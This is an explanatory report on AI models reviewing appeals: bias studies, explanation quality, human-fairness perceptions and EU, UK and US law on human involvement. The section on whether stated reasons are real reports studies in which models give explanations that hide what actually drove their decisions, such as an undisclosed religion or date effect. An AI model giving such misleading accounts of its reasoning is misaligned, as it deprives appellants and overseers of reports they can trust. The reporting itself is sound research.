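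Legal tests that state a person's characteristics outright have had less reassuring results than the tests of names. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) changed one characteristic at a time in Chinese criminal cases and asked 16 models to sentence the defendant. They tested 65 characteristics, such as the defendant's ethnicity and the judge's age, and left out cases where the law might make a characteristic relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Bias was most pronounced for demographic characteristics. Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer.

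The contrast may arise partly because a sentence measured in months can show shifts too small to change a yes-or-no ruling. The models were also older than most of those in the 2026 name tests, and they may have learned patterns from Chinese court records. An appeals desk should therefore be cautious about relying on hiring studies, especially if its model also sets the length of a suspension or the size of a refund.

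In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), models made choices about immigration applicants. Most nationalities had no statistically significant effect on those choices, but the models somewhat favoured candidates from more privileged groups. Evidence on stated disability is weaker. Hartmann and colleagues had too few suitable sentences to draw a conclusion about it from their swap test, and the services they tested were scoring hate speech rather than deciding appeals.

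A company could test a model with two sets of appeals that mention a disability. In the first set, the disability has no bearing on the rule, so adding it to the appeal should not change the ruling. In the second, the disability explains a missed deadline under a rule that allows exceptions, so adding it should change the ruling. A model that ignored disability completely would pass the first test and fail the second.

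### Are human adjudicators fairer?

Human adjudicators are often at least as biased as the models in these tests. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large US companies in which employers favoured white-associated names by 1.6 points. Most of the later models had smaller gaps than that, whichever group they favoured. A gap of a given number of points is also larger in proportion when fewer people succeed. In an older experiment in Boston and Chicago, employers called back so few people that a gap of 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks for white-associated names. Vohra and Ravikiran's models accepted 56% of job applications, so the same gap would have been much smaller in proportion.

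Language models are less biased than people in some ways and more biased in others. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige influenced models less than it influenced people, but that models showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people's character because someone has wronged them. This effect might benefit appellants who present themselves as victims of fraud.

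Asylum decisions can depend heavily on the human adjudicator. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) reports that grant rates in US immigration courts varied by judge, court, and the applicant's nationality and language. Applicants with lawyers won more often, and female judges were more likely to grant asylum. Some of the difference between nationalities is surely justified, because people from repressive countries have better claims on average. The differences between judges are harder to justify where clerks assign cases at random.

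If a single model decided every appeal, the outcome would no longer depend on which reviewer got the case, but any bias the model had would affect every case. A model is much easier to test, though, because a company can send it thousands of paired files in a day, whereas a staff member would soon notice reading Dana's story again under a second name.

### How many appeals it takes to see a gap

Live results need large numbers. Suppose the model reverses 25% of decisions for one group and 30% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a company needs about

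$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.25\times0.75+0.30\times0.70)}{(0.30-0.25)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

separate appeals from each group. Amazon's published live results covered 136 appeals in total. For a small linguistic minority, a company might wait years to collect enough.

A paired test needs fewer appeals because each one serves as its own comparison. If the model rules differently on 10% of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect a five-point gap. But those pairs measure only how the model reads an appeal, and would miss most of Group B's disadvantage in the invented example.

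A gap between groups' success rates in live appeals is also hard to interpret. Group B might win less often because its members send weaker evidence, or because the model is biased against them. Equal success rates can hide bias. If Group B's members appeal only when their cases are very strong, they should win more often than Group A's, and equal rates would mean that something was wrong.

### What the remedies can lose

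Removing names is easy and prevents direct name bias. The marketplace would need consistent placeholders so the model could still check whether the name on Dana's invoice matches the name on her account. But Orita and colleagues' models marked down learners even without any information about who the learners were. Removing every mention of religion or disability would go further, but it would also delete the grounds of some appeals.

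Rewriting appeals in standard language could help people who write in dialect or make errors, and many appellants already use AI for this. But rewriting can change what they said. If "I think he sent the papers" becomes "he sent the papers", the appellant has made a claim she can't support. Adding "I think" to a firm statement could make it look doubtful, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues' results suggest would hurt her. Haq and Saldías also cite research in which models distorted the sentiment of African American English. The appellant should be able to correct the new version before the model decides the appeal, and the original should stay in the file.

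Basu and Chakraborty had models fill in a fixed list of facts, then used ordinary code to apply the rules. With this method, irrelevant changes flipped fewer decisions for seven of nine models, and the median reduction across all nine was 49%. It made no difference for Claude Opus 4.6, which already had few flips, and it raised GPT-5.2's flip rate from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted facts inconsistently. Fixed rules also can't account for circumstances that nobody anticipated, which are one reason people appeal.

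Kondapally and colleagues found that telling a model to be fair often reduced dialect bias, but the results varied with the wording of the instruction and from run to run. Training a model to give both dialects the same scores narrowed some gaps and widened others.

Setting a separate pass mark for each language could address the problem that Zhou and colleagues found, but only if the system identifies the language correctly. When they wrapped Hindi text in English, a standard tool labelled 44% of the examples as English. Applying the English pass mark to this mixed text raised the share that passed from 50% to 75%. An appellant could mix languages to exploit this, or do so innocently and be judged against the wrong pass mark.

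Monitoring results by group can reveal problems that a paired test would miss, but the company must know each person's group. The company could ask appellants to volunteer this information and withhold it from the reviewer model, though those who answer may not be typical. It would also have to recheck a sample of decisions that nobody appealed. In the invented example, 80% of the wronged people in Group B never appeal, so appeal statistics would omit them.

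## Do the model's written reasons help the person who lost?

A model's written reasons often help a losing appellant less than they appear to. The model can give a reason that is true and relevant but useless to the appellant, because other grounds for refusal remain. The best models of 2026 seldom do this in simple cases, but they do it more often as the number of grounds increases. When the model also made the ruling, the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the decision.

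Suppose the marketplace upholds Dana's suspension and sends her a letter explaining why. The letter can show her that the reviewer read her appeal. It can also give her something specific to challenge if she takes the case further, which is one purpose of the legal duties to give reasons. And it may help her win next time, if she can work out from it what to send or change. Researchers use the term "recourse" for a change the appellant can make that would lead to a different decision.

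A letter can show that the model processed an appeal without telling the person how to improve it. If Dana's letter mentions her invoice and her house move but identifies no problem with either, she doesn't know what to fix.

### True reasons that don't help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in. Under federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a model that had the rules and the application, explained only that the family's assets were over the limit. That was true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, the agency would still refuse it for owning a home.

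The general result is that one reason helps only if it shares a fact with every other reason for refusal. A reason here means a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal by itself. Let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be all the reasons in a case, and let $C$ be the facts that the explanation cites, leaving out whatever the person is asking for. Changing the cited facts can reverse the decision exactly when

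$$C \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The family's reasons were {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that cites only assets misses the second.

Now suppose the marketplace suspends sellers who have an unverified supplier and a new bank account, or an unverified supplier and complaints from buyers. Both reasons apply to Dana, but proof that her wholesaler is genuine removes both, because each requires an unverified supplier. If her identity document has also expired, and that alone is enough for a suspension, this proof is not enough to overturn the decision.

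### How often models leave people stuck

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs that return an exact decision. Four control access to computer systems, and the others cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several reasons, fixing just one correct reason left the person refused at least 96% of the time. The exception was a set of rules modelled on GitHub, where the reasons all share a fact about the user's role.

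Twenty models then wrote 141,750 explanations for up to 420 refusals, half of them chosen because they had several reasons. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and the program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand and got the same result for 95% of them.

When a refusal had several reasons, 11 small open models offered recourse 23% to 70% of the time, four mid-sized ones 44% to 97%, and five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, 92% to 99%. The averages fell in every group as the number of reasons grew.

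| Reasons for refusal | Small open models | Small open models told to name every rule | Four open models with reasoning switched on | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

These figures overstate how helpful the explanations are, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even if the reader couldn't tell which change to make. In a stricter test, 13 models wrote to the applicant directly, and following their advice exactly as given led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases. That test included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna but not the strongest models.

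Some people can't do anything to change the result. For example, a housing applicant refused for several reasons may have a conviction that permanently bars admission. Of the possible combinations of facts that give several reasons for refusal, 45% for food assistance and 86% for public housing left the applicant with no workable way to change the result. These percentages count combinations, not people, so the shares among real applicants may differ. The most useful thing to tell people in this position is that reapplying won't help, but the study didn't measure whether the models told them this.

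### Checking the advice before sending it

A company might have a second model check each letter, but the result depends heavily on the question it asks. Arunkumar V had three judge models rate explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. These high ratings were in a sense right, since most of the reasons were true. But given one explanation that offered recourse and one that didn't, the ratings would rank the one with recourse higher only 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

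When asked whether the person would succeed by changing exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna ranked the pairs correctly 97% of the time, Gemma-4-31B 92%, and Qwen3.8-27B only 67%, so a company would have to test its judge model before relying on it.

The simplest fix was to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. This improved the results of all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The explanations became longer, and most of the small models cited more facts unrelated to the refusal. Telling three small models to explain exactly what would need to change made almost no difference. But when the program gave them the full list of reasons, the same three models offered recourse 95% of the time on average.

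A model also needs the rules to offer recourse reliably. Gemma-4-31B offered recourse in 97% of cases when it had the rules and in 58% when it saw only the request and the refusal. In public housing cases, the rate fell from 100% to 15%. Appeals against statistical systems may have the same problem. If a reviewer model receives a fraud score of 0.93 without knowing what produced it, it can write Dana a fluent explanation of the suspension but has little basis for telling her how to lower the score.

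The study covered refusals under exact rules, and the models explained decisions that a program had made. Many appeals depend on judgement, such as whether an invoice is convincing, and no program can list every reason in advance. The marketplace could still test its letters. Before telling Dana that she lost because she hadn't proved that her wholesaler is registered, it could add that proof to a copy of her file and run the reviewer model again. If the model still upholds the suspension, the letter is incomplete. The test would matter most if she had only one more chance to file, because without it she would use that chance to send proof that wouldn't change the result.

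### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

When a model makes the ruling itself, its explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasons are not the ones that produced the ruling. Dana may then spend her next appeal answering a point that had no effect on the ruling.

Researchers usually measure this by giving the model two versions of a case that differ in one detail, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the model's reasons mention that detail. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding one sentence about a loan applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model didn't cite religion either time. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan, but judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved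 the loan.

A different decision in one pair of applications could be random variation, but across 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The effect is small, so most applicants would have got the same decision whatever their religion, but someone who read only the model's reasons would almost certainly have missed the effect.

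*The Judge Who Never Admits* found larger hidden influences, though in older models. Six models chose the better of two answers, each with an irrelevant label such as a date. Swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" changed how often GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions, and it never mentioned the date in its reasons. Two open models mentioned the date about half the time on the same questions but were still swayed by it. Disclosing an irrelevant influence therefore doesn't protect the appellant, although it makes the problem easier to spot.

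Not every omission is this serious. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested eight set-ups of five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5. Each model matched 100 invented clients with financial advisers and named the three most influential of 18 facts about the client. In 57.6% of responses, changing some unnamed fact altered the recommendation more often than changing the least influential named one. This figure overstates the problem, because it comes from comparing the weakest of three facts with the strongest of 15, with only three trials for each fact, so chance alone would produce many such cases. On a second task, where each input contained only three or four relevant features, the figure was 25.8%.

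Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied four smaller models. They fitted a simple statistical model to each language model's past choices between two options, such as two drugs that differed in safety and efficacy. The statistical model predicted new choices correctly about 80% of the time. The factor that the language model called most important matched the one that best explained its choices only 61% of the time, although some of the mismatches may be errors in the statistical model. The explanations were not arbitrary, though, because the language models almost never named the irrelevant factors that the researchers had deliberately added, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

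The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which had 18 models answer questions and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each would answer a slightly different question, with and without seeing its explanation. Dana has a similar problem, since she wants to know how the model would rule if she changed something. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger model, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own criteria.

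But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would not swerve.

Larger models seem better at identifying what would change their own decisions, according to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). That study also found that one way of prompting produced explanations closer to human ones but less faithful, so a company can't judge the reasons in its letters by how natural they look. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, points out that asking a model to explain itself may influence the decision. A marketplace should therefore test its reviewer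 with the same request for reasons that it will use on real appeals.

### Should a model write the reasons for a public decision?

In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) argue that agencies should not use a language model to justify decisions nobody can explain. They imagine an agency that scores benefit claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past successful claims. Nobody can explain the scores, so the agency has a language model write a justification in the style of earlier rulings. The claimant would then receive a plausible text that played no part in the decision.

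They argue partly that a model which predicts the next word can't reliably identify the grounds of a decision. They also point to invented facts and bias, but say that fixing those faults wouldn't be enough, because the reasons would still be made to fit the result. They add that a judge who has to write out the reasons for a hasty ruling sometimes discovers that the law doesn't support it, and may never discover this if a model instantly produces a good argument for the judge's first thought.

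Pasquale and Malgieri accept some automation. An automated system could quickly approve the most urgent and obvious disability claims, without written reasons. In one year's worth of US claims, 36% of about a million applicants succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people waited for benefits they eventually got. But Pasquale and Malgieri would never let an automated system deny benefits to someone whose application had met a low threshold of plausibility. On that view, an agency should be least willing to automate letters that uphold refusals.

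The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has proposed a more permissive standard, which others reject. He would accept AI-written rationales that are indistinguishable from the work of competent human judges. The Polish exam described earlier shows a weakness in this test, since the jury members found the models' judgments convincing until they read them closely.

A stronger defence relies on a human official who checks the draft. The official can verify the facts, the rule and the steps between them without knowing how the model produced the text. If they check these and agree, they can adopt the reasons as their own, and those reasons, rather than the model's internal workings, are the grounds of the decision. This defence implies that if nobody meaningfully checks the draft, its text can't count as the reasons for the decision, because it doesn't reveal what led the model to its result.

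The evidence supports parts of both positions. Models' explanations helped the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study, so they must contain some useful information about the models' grounds. But "not reliably" is a fair description when at least one explanation in 20 misleads everyone who uses it. Pasquale and Malgieri's objection is strongest in the case they describe, where one system has to justify another system's score. The defence works best when the file contains everything that matters and the official has time to read it. It is weaker in Dana's case, because an official can confirm that a draft describes her invoice accurately without learning whether the wholesaler exists. It also doesn't answer Pasquale and Malgieri's point about writing, since an official can check someone else's argument without having to construct one.

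### What makes a decision seem fair

People tend to see automated decisions as less fair than human ones, and good reasons can narrow the gap. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) presented 4,250 people in Germany with fictional decisions, made by either a human or an automated system, about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Participants saw no reasons, an empty reference to the "applicable regulations", the general rule, or the rule applied to the person's own case. Some of the case-specific reasons explained what had caused the result, and others explained what would have had to be different for the result to change.

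Decisions seemed fairer with individual reasons than with abstract reasons or none. Individual reasons helped automated decisions more than human ones, and in some cases made them seem effectively as fair as human ones. But the participants were judging the procedure and could not tell whether the stated reasons had produced the decision. They might have given the same rating to a persuasive explanation that did not reflect how the decision was made.

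Adding a human can have a similar effect. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) used two experiments with 7,651 participants to compare the perceived fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, and by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants saw the combination as being as fair as a human alone, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. Human review completely closed the fairness gap between algorithm and human among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which an organisation makes a flawed automated process look legitimate by adding a person who does very little.

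It may also matter which person reviews the appeal. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that a decision-maker's profile influenced how fair people thought the process was, because it affected how able and honest the decision-maker seemed. This suggests that a platform could make its appeals seem fairer by describing its reviewers' qualifications, even if the reviewers had no time to use them.

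Most of this research asks people about hypothetical cases, usually first decisions rather than appeals. A seller who has lost her income may care less about procedure than the participants in these studies do. Pfeuffer reports an online experiment with 929 participants in which whether the outcome was favourable was the strongest single predictor of how fair people thought an AI system's decision was. Appeals letters with reasons go mostly to people who lost, so a platform shouldn't expect good wording to satisfy them all.

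### Legitimacy and accuracy

*Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that a platform's legitimacy matters more than its accuracy. A platform is legitimate if people have good grounds to accept its power over them. Platforms restrict speech without the democratic approval that governments can claim, so they must justify their power in other ways. Users can reasonably expect accurate, fast and transparent decisions in easy cases. In hard cases, where people from different cultures may disagree about the correct answer, what matters is a reasoned explanation and a chance to take part. On this view, language models are most useful for separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, gathering context for human reviewers and helping users participate.

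This argument is persuasive for questions about what a rule should cover. If the marketplace's policy on refurbished goods is unclear, Dana deserves an explanation of how the marketplace read it and a chance to argue for another reading. The argument is less persuasive for questions of fact. Her headphones are either genuine or counterfeit, and if they are genuine, no explanation makes up for the loss of her shop. Also, if better letters lead appellants to accept more refusals, fewer will challenge the wrong ones, and the platform will find fewer of its mistakes.

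A company needs to know whether what appellants wrote could have changed the ruling, as well as whether they felt heard. A language model can easily make people feel heard after any ruling by writing a letter that addresses them by name, repeats their arguments and explains the result kindly. A company that measured only satisfaction could therefore improve its figures by rewriting its letters, without correcting any mistaken rulings.

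The earlier test of persuadability can measure this if it includes appeals with a decisive document or a sound point about the rule. If adding the document or point rarely changes the ruling, the model isn't taking appeals into account, even if its letters mention every document the appellants sent.

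## What human involvement does the law require?

In the European Union, a person must take part when a large platform handles its users' complaints, although the law is vague about how much that person must do. In the United States, the requirement depends on who made the first decision. A state agency that refuses a benefit must offer the claimant a fair hearing, but a marketplace that suspends a seller has few duties to the seller beyond those in its contract. Most of the relevant laws let a model draft a ruling for a person to sign, so many disputes are about whether the person really decided anything.

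### Complaints to platforms in the EU

The rule closest to Dana's case is in the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires online platforms to run a free complaints system for users who have lost posts, accounts or earnings, and for people who reported content that the platform left up. Under Article 20(6), which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The rule protects businesses as well as individuals, but it exempts small platforms, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover.

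The DSA doesn't stop a marketplace from suspending Dana automatically in the first place. It restricts automation only when she complains.

The law is less clear on whether a person has to read every complaint. On a loose reading, the model could rule on individual cases while trained staff supervised the system by checking samples and adjusting its instructions. On a stricter reading, a person must contribute to each decision, because the ban on full automation applies to decisions rather than systems. The Act's preamble gives some support to the stricter reading by calling for human review where complaint systems use automated means, though this could mean review of the system as a whole.

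Enforcement has done little to settle the question. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems broke the DSA because users could not add explanations or evidence. That finding doesn't establish whether a person must read what users send. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) describes a test in which the German group, which supports victims of online abuse, filed 134 internal complaints with five very large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. Most complaints in such a test come from people who want content removed, so they are weaker evidence about banned users. The European Parliament question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* cites a report that proceedings often went more than 90 or 180 days without a decision. It also asks how the Commission enforces the ban on fully automated complaint decisions,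 which is hard for an outsider to check.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

For decisions outside platforms, the main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

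A bank that uses the contract exception to refuse loans automatically could have a model answer objections first, but it must provide a human to any applicant who asks for one. Article 22 would protect Dana if she trades under her own name. If she sells through a company, she would probably have to rely on the DSA.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have let a company call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft compromise among national governments dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. The governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament still had to settle its own, according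 to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies until the governments and Parliament agree on a text.

### When does a human's part count?

Guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 require human oversight to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a program's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as fully automated.

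The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers for alleged fraud and said that a specialist team had reviewed their cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not established the reviewers' qualifications, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to disclose more about its automated scoring, including drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles.

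Under the ruling, a company that runs an appeals desk has the burden of proving what its staff did, so a signature or a line in a policy document won't be enough. To defend Dana's refusal, a marketplace would need a record of what the reviewer read, what they could have changed and why they agreed with the model.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score a bank had used to refuse someone a loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that only the bank had made a decision. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another refuse the loan.

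The same reasoning could count against using a reviewer model whose recommendations staff nearly always accept. But the court didn't specify how much reliance is too much, and an acceptance rate alone can't show how much staff relied on the model. Amazon's second reviewers nearly always ruled as its model recommended. They could have approved recommendations without reading them, or investigated each case and found that the model was usually right. A court would need other evidence to know which they did.

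In a further ruling in February 2025, the Court of Justice considered what explanation a person can demand. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that a company might meet this duty by explaining how different data would have changed the result, which is close to what researchers call recourse.

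### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed others with low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, which helped with the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

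Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It also said that its policies included human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that by October Uber had stopped the violations and appealed against the fine. The courts have not yet given a final ruling.

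The regulator treated even a temporary suspension as significant because drivers lost income, so Dana's nineteen days without sales would probably qualify. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) also quotes a statement by the regulator's deputy chair that "these decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." If the courts agree, a company can't make an unlawful automated suspension lawful just by offering a human appeal afterwards.

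### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive turns that objection into an explicit rule for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being", with no exception for contracts or consent.

Article 11 then gives the worker a written statement of reasons, no later than the day the decision takes effect, and access to a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the decision. If the worker requests a review, the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. Article 11 is headed "Human review", but its paragraph on review requests only requires a reply and doesn't specify who must do the review. A platform might argue that a model could write the reply if a person had made the original decision. That argument looks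 weak for a suspension, because refusing the appeal extends the worker's loss of income and could be a decision of "equivalent detriment" under Article 10.

The directive also requires platforms to give the staff who oversee these systems the power to override automated decisions, and bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for using it. The GDPR guidelines mention authority but not retaliation, even though retaliation could easily make that authority useless.

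Most of these rights are not yet enforceable against companies. National governments had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into their own laws, and all but four missed it (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published a day earlier, lists only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having met the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three. Germany and Denmark had not even published drafts. Because a directive generally binds governments and not private companies, a courier in Berlin still has to rely on the GDPR.

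Simet and Bacciarelli also cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers. The survey relies on workers' own reports, but it suggests why the directive requires human involvement both before and after a suspension.

The directive wouldn't help Dana, because she sells goods and not her labour.

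### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used to judge eligibility for public benefits, grade students, assess creditworthiness or help decide whether to dismiss workers. A model reviewing appeals in these areas could well be high-risk. The Act's high-risk list does not include ordinary content moderation or marketplace suspensions.

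Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough), disregard the output and stop the system. The duty covers design and staffing, but for most systems it doesn't require a person to approve each ruling, so an agency could comply with Article 14 and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

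Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a high-risk system's output a right to an explanation. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the summary in agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*. A claimant could learn from this that a model drafted the ruling, but Article 86 wouldn't entitle them to a new ruling.

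These duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed the high-risk obligations for such uses to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It is less clear whether the delay affects Article 86. That article is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, lists no change to it. But the right to an explanation applies only if a system is high-risk, and the rules for that classification are in the chapter with the later deadline. A claimant who demanded an explanation today would have an arguable case at best.

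The list also covers systems that help courts apply the law, and similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. The Act's preamble limits the latter to disputes whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. A reviewer model at a body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions aren't binding, might therefore not be subject to the high-risk rules.

### The United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, moving Britain from a general ban on significant automated decisions to a general permission with safeguards. The new rules took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now make most kinds of significant decision automatically, provided it informs the person and lets them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about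 health or religion.

The Act counts a decision as fully automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When assessing whether involvement was meaningful, the organisation has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful, so the definition could change without a new Act.

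The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had already explained what human involvement requires in its guidance on AI under the earlier law. It said reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They shouldn't routinely apply recommendations. The regulator set out to update its guidance for the new Act, but the Act's wording is close enough to the old guidance that a company ignoring these points would be taking a risk.

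The change has less effect on appeals than on initial decisions. A British lender, for example, has more freedom to refuse an application automatically, but a borrower who contests the refusal can still insist that a person review it.

### Public benefits in the United States

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits. It called an impartial decision-maker essential and required the decision to rest on the law and the evidence from the hearing. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the requirements more flexible. Courts now decide which procedures are required by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

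The judges in 1970 plainly imagined a human, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software can be an impartial decision-maker. Under the *Mathews* test, an agency could argue that an accurate model lowers the risk of error. A claimant could reply that a model can't question a witness or notice missing evidence. Sometimes more specific rules make this argument unnecessary. Federal regulations on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, require hearings to be conducted by "impartial officials or other individuals" who were not directly involved in the first decision. When a state denies a claim for unemployment benefits, federal law requires a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal.

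*Morgan v. United States* (1936), an older case about livestock market rates, is more useful for drafts that a person signs, as in Nevada. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The official could let subordinates sift and analyse the evidence, but had to consider it personally. By analogy, a referee could use a model's summary and draft as long as the referee also weighed the evidence. A claimant would struggle to prove that the referee hadn't done so, because the court said in a 1941 ruling in the same dispute that judges should not normally probe how an official reached a decision. European courts put more of the burden of proof on the organisation, as in the Uber case in Amsterdam.

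Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, accused claimants of fraud and imposed penalties without human involvement. A state review later found that about 93% of some 22,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. Federal and state courts allowed claimants to sue over violations of due process. Those cases were largely about inadequate notice and the lack of a chance to respond, so they don't establish that a model could never decide an appeal after a proper hearing.

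### Insurers and private companies in the United States

Some states require human involvement only when a health insurer decides against the patient. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another competent licensed professional, not AI, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must consider the patient's own circumstances. Insurers may still approve care automatically.

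Texas went further in 2025 by barring companies that review whether care is necessary from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". If a model drafts a refusal and a doctor signs it, the model has arguably made part of the determination. But the law allows AI for administrative support, and an insurer would probably describe drafting that way. California's rule seems to permit the same draft as long as the clinician makes the decision.

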